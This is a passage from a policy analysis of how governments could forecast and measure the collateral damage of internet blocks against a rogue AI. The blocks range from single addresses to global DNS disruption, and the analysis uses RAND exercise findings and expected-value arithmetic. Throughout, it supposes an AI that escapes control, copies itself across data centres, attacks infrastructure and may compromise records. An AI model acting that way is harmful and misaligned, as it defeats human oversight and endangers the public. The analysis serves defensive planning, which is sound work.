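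*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and disrupting networks, and Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity. Gruetzemacher proposes moving to a higher class when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage the response would cause. Applying that rule requires an estimate of the collateral damage from each response, but the paper gives no numerical estimates.

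The papers differ on how useful the intermediate steps would be. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most desirable against a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident involving more than one data centre would seldom involve just two or three, because the AI would probably have spread much further. If so, officials might have to choose between a very small action and a very large one.

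Officials would probably ask for intermediate options. RAND ran four exercises in 2025 in which participants played senior US security officials facing a cyberattack that turned out to come from rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted ways to shut down specific robots, vehicles and utility controls instead of all of them, and asked for estimates of the wider social and economic impact of emergency measures. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, so the exercises are better evidence of the questions such a crisis would raise than of what a government would do.

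### Five actions, graded

The table grades how well anyone could forecast the collateral damage from each network action. The grades are inferences from research on smaller blocks, and none of these papers grades network actions this way. "Moderate" means a careful forecast would probably get the order of magnitude right. "Low" means it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and "very low" means nobody has a tested forecasting method.

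| Action | Method | Closest precedent | Trust in a forecast | What observers could learn live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block single addresses | Count the domains at each address and weight them by use | Austria in 2022; Spain since 2025 | Moderate | Which addresses fail on which providers, within minutes or hours |
| Block hosting subnets | The same, plus the hosting company's records | Russia's action against Telegram in 2018 | Low, or moderate with those records | Failing websites, but few of the failures in apps and internal systems |
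| Block one cloud provider | Count the services in its networks and test what depends on them | Russia's partial blocks of cloud companies; Amazon's accidental fault in 2025 | Low | The overall loss of traffic within minutes; dependent services over days |
| Cut a country's external links | Economic calculators and records of past shutdowns | Iran in January 2026 | Moderate for the number of people affected, low for the cost | The start and extent within minutes; much less about conditions inside |
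| Disrupt global routing or DNS | None tested | Accidental faults at single networks | Very low | Very little, and early readings could mislead |

The forecast for single addresses gets the best grade because researchers can look up many of the sites at an address beforehand and check afterwards which connections failed. The grade assumes a fixed list of addresses and a recent DNS scan. It would be lower if the AI kept moving and the government kept adding addresses to the list.

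The effects on subnets are hard to estimate mainly because DNS records don't reveal every machine in a range. Nobody finished working out which services were using the addresses on Russia's 2018 list. A forecast based on domain names could include most of the busy websites in a subnet and still miss a hospital's internal booking system.

Blocking a whole cloud provider makes the affected websites easier to count, because it no longer matters which of the provider's addresses a site uses, but it makes the harm to services that depend on the provider much harder to estimate. An assessor could study the October 2025 fault at Amazon for clues about hidden dependencies, though it affected only one region of Amazon's cloud.

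Cutting a country's external links affects nearly everyone who uses foreign services, so the number of people affected is comparatively easy to estimate. The cost is harder to estimate. Even without NetLoss's implausibly low figure, the daily estimates for Iran differed by a factor of eight. Iran's experience may also be a poor guide to a country that relies more heavily on foreign cloud companies. Domestic traffic could continue there, but many domestic services might fail because part of their software runs abroad.

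Adding up national estimates would leave out much of the harm from an action on global routing or DNS, because the national calculators assume that the rest of the world still works. A bank could then move operations abroad, or a hospital could order supplies from another country. The precedents are also much smaller. Vermeer mentions a 2020 outage at CenturyLink/Level 3, a backbone company, whose network kept using routes that neighbouring networks had tried to withdraw. That fault shows how one network can prolong an outage, but it is little help in estimating what would happen if all the largest networks failed together.

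### How a rogue AI differs from a banned website

Censors usually want to stop people from reaching a service. A government fighting a rogue AI would also want to stop the AI's copies from reaching one another and spreading to new machines, which changes who the blocking would harm.

The Spanish football blocks don't affect most traffic between servers. A government acting against a rogue AI would probably want to stop that traffic too. Many connections that keep working during a Spanish block would then fail, including those between payment systems and a bank's servers, and between websites and the companies that store their files. A forecast of collateral outages based on the Spanish data could therefore be far too low, even if the government blocked the same addresses.

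Blocking could also do more damage because of where the copies run. Blocking Snowflake proxies would cut off few popular websites because most of the proxies were on home internet connections. Large AI models need powerful processors, most of which are in data centres. If the copies ran mainly at large cloud companies, alongside the systems of banks, hospitals and governments, a blocker would have few networks it could block first with little damage. The location of the copies is a guess, though, and smaller models could spread to home computers, where blocking would do damage more like that of blocking Snowflake.

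The list of targets would also be less certain than a court's list of pirate sites. In RAND's exercises, a week passed before investigators established that AI agents were behind the attack. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding a rogue AI's hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

An incomplete list is a bigger problem when the target can replicate. Suppose investigators find the addresses of 60% of the copies, and 79% of those copies are still there a day later, as was true of the Snowflake proxies:

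Share of copies blocked = 0.60 × 0.79 ≈ 47%

If the remaining 53% of active copies doubled every day, they would return to their original number in about 22 hours, while the innocent sites at the blocked addresses would still be unreachable.

The number of innocent sites lost per target is therefore a less useful measure here than for censorship. A provider that prevents half the visits to a pirate stream gets roughly half the benefit of a complete block, but stopping half the copies of a replicating AI might only delay it by a day. That delay could still be valuable if engineers used it to repair the machines the AI was exploiting.

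Unlike a football block, a block on an AI would have no predictable end. Gruetzemacher recommends keeping each measure against a hostile AI in place until officials verify that the threat is gone. If that could take anywhere from two days to 200, the total cost would be uncertain by a factor of about 100 even if the daily cost were known exactly. The daily cost would also change over time, and Gruetzemacher warns that days of disruption could cause severe shocks to supply chains.

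### Measuring damage without a control

A global action would leave no unaffected network to use as a control, and existing systems could misread the result.

OONI's rule for Spain relies on successful control measurements, so it would show no blocking if a routing failure made an address unreachable from both Spain and Frankfurt. IODA's staff would normally suspect their own equipment if the same drop appeared in unrelated parts of the world, but a global cut would cause a real drop everywhere.

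Researchers could still compare conditions before and after the action, but the AI might be causing damage at the same time. In RAND's exercises, the attack disrupted vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. If hospitals lost access to their records an hour after a shutdown began, researchers might be unable to tell whether the shutdown or the attack was responsible.

If governments cut connections in one region a few hours before the next, the second region could serve as a temporary control for estimating collateral outages. The control would be imperfect because cutting connections in the first region would also disrupt services in the second. The delay would give the AI more time to spread, so officials would have to decide whether the information was worth that risk.

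A DNS shutdown trial short enough to be safe would reveal little about the damage from a longer shutdown, and could give false reassurance. If the root servers stopped working for an hour, most people might notice nothing because other servers would still have the records they needed. But Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day.

Volunteer tests, remote probes, browser error reports and online complaints all depend on the internet, so a lack of reports from a region could mean either that nothing was wrong there or that nobody could report a problem.

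A test device could store its results and upload them once connections returned, so researchers might be able to reconstruct the damage. This would help with planning but come too late to inform the decision to continue or stop the action. To get live information, governments could arrange in advance for hospitals, electricity companies and banks to report by radio or over separate networks. Participants in one of RAND's exercises reached a similar conclusion about coordination, because they expected the AI to have compromised much of the ordinary telecommunications system.

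### What cloud companies know

Estimates would be better if cloud companies cooperated. Outside researchers have to infer from DNS records who uses an address, while the company that owns it has customer accounts and traffic records. Those records also cover machines without a domain name, such as the servers behind phone apps and companies' internal systems. The company could count the active customers in a subnet, see which were busy in the past hour and warn the most important ones before a block began.

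It might also make the block unnecessary. If the company can identify the account running an AI's copies, it can turn off those machines and leave the other customers alone. The collateral damage could be close to zero, whereas blocking the subnet could disrupt thousands of services.

Governments would have little choice but to rely on such help. Participants in RAND's exercises recognised that the US government can directly observe little of an AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments improve information sharing and the tracking of computing resources.

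Cloud companies' records have limits too. A company knows that a payment firm rents 50 of its servers, but probably not how many shops rely on that firm. It has no records of copies of the AI on home computers or at a competitor. A block on its own network would also cost it money, so officials would have reason to check its damage estimate. If the AI had broken into the company's systems, the records might be unreliable.

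### When a rough estimate is enough

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still settle a decision. Let *L* be the damage the AI would do if nobody stopped it, *p* the chance that a block would stop it, and *C* the collateral cost. Ignoring any partial benefit, the block is worth imposing if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the AI would otherwise do $50 billion of damage. With invented figures for two possible blocks:

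| Block | Chance of stopping the AI | Expected damage prevented | Collateral cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several subnets | 5% | $2.5 billion | $1 million–$100 million |
| A whole cloud provider | 20% | $10 billion | $500 million–$50 billion |

The harm from blocking the subnet is uncertain by a factor of 100, but the block is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so a better forecast would not change the decision. The possible harm from blocking the cloud provider ranges from well below the expected benefit to well above it, so a more precise estimate could be very valuable.

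The chance of success can matter as much as the cost. If the subnet block had a 0.1% chance of working instead of 5%, the expected benefit would be only $50 million, and the answer would depend on the exact cost. Nobody has good evidence for these probabilities. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

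Gruetzemacher's rule for moving to a higher class leaves out this probability and compares the damage from the incident with the damage from the response, as if the response were sure to work. If a measure has a 10% chance of success, the damage it could prevent should be at least ten times the damage it would cause. The comparison should also count only future damage, since a block can't undo harm the AI has already done.

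The damage from the AI would be at least as hard to estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. Its axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so the plot helps to compare scenarios but doesn't give a value for *L*.

The cost of a global shutdown can be estimated in a similar way, although the result is too crude to be a forecast. Suppose the world economy produces $300 billion a day. If the shutdown stopped 4% of that output, the share of Iran's economy that its officials attribute to the digital sector, it would cost $12 billion a day. If it stopped half, because power, transport and payments also failed, it would cost $150 billion a day. A week would then cost between $84 billion and about $1 trillion, not counting deaths. If the action had a 10% chance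 of success, it would make sense only if success would prevent at least $840 billion in damage under the low estimate, or about $10 trillion under the high one.

That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out a global shutdown for an incident that threatens $50 billion of damage. If the AI threatened human survival, nearly any estimate of the economic cost would be less than the damage at stake. The decision would then depend on whether the shutdown would work and whether it would hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI.

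Waiting for a better estimate also gives the rogue AI more time to copy itself. If the number of copies doubles every day, officials who spend two days studying the collateral damage would face four times as many. They could avoid much of that delay by working with cloud companies before any emergency to prepare a daily cost range for each major network and a list of the critical services that use it. They would have to update both regularly, because customers move between networks.
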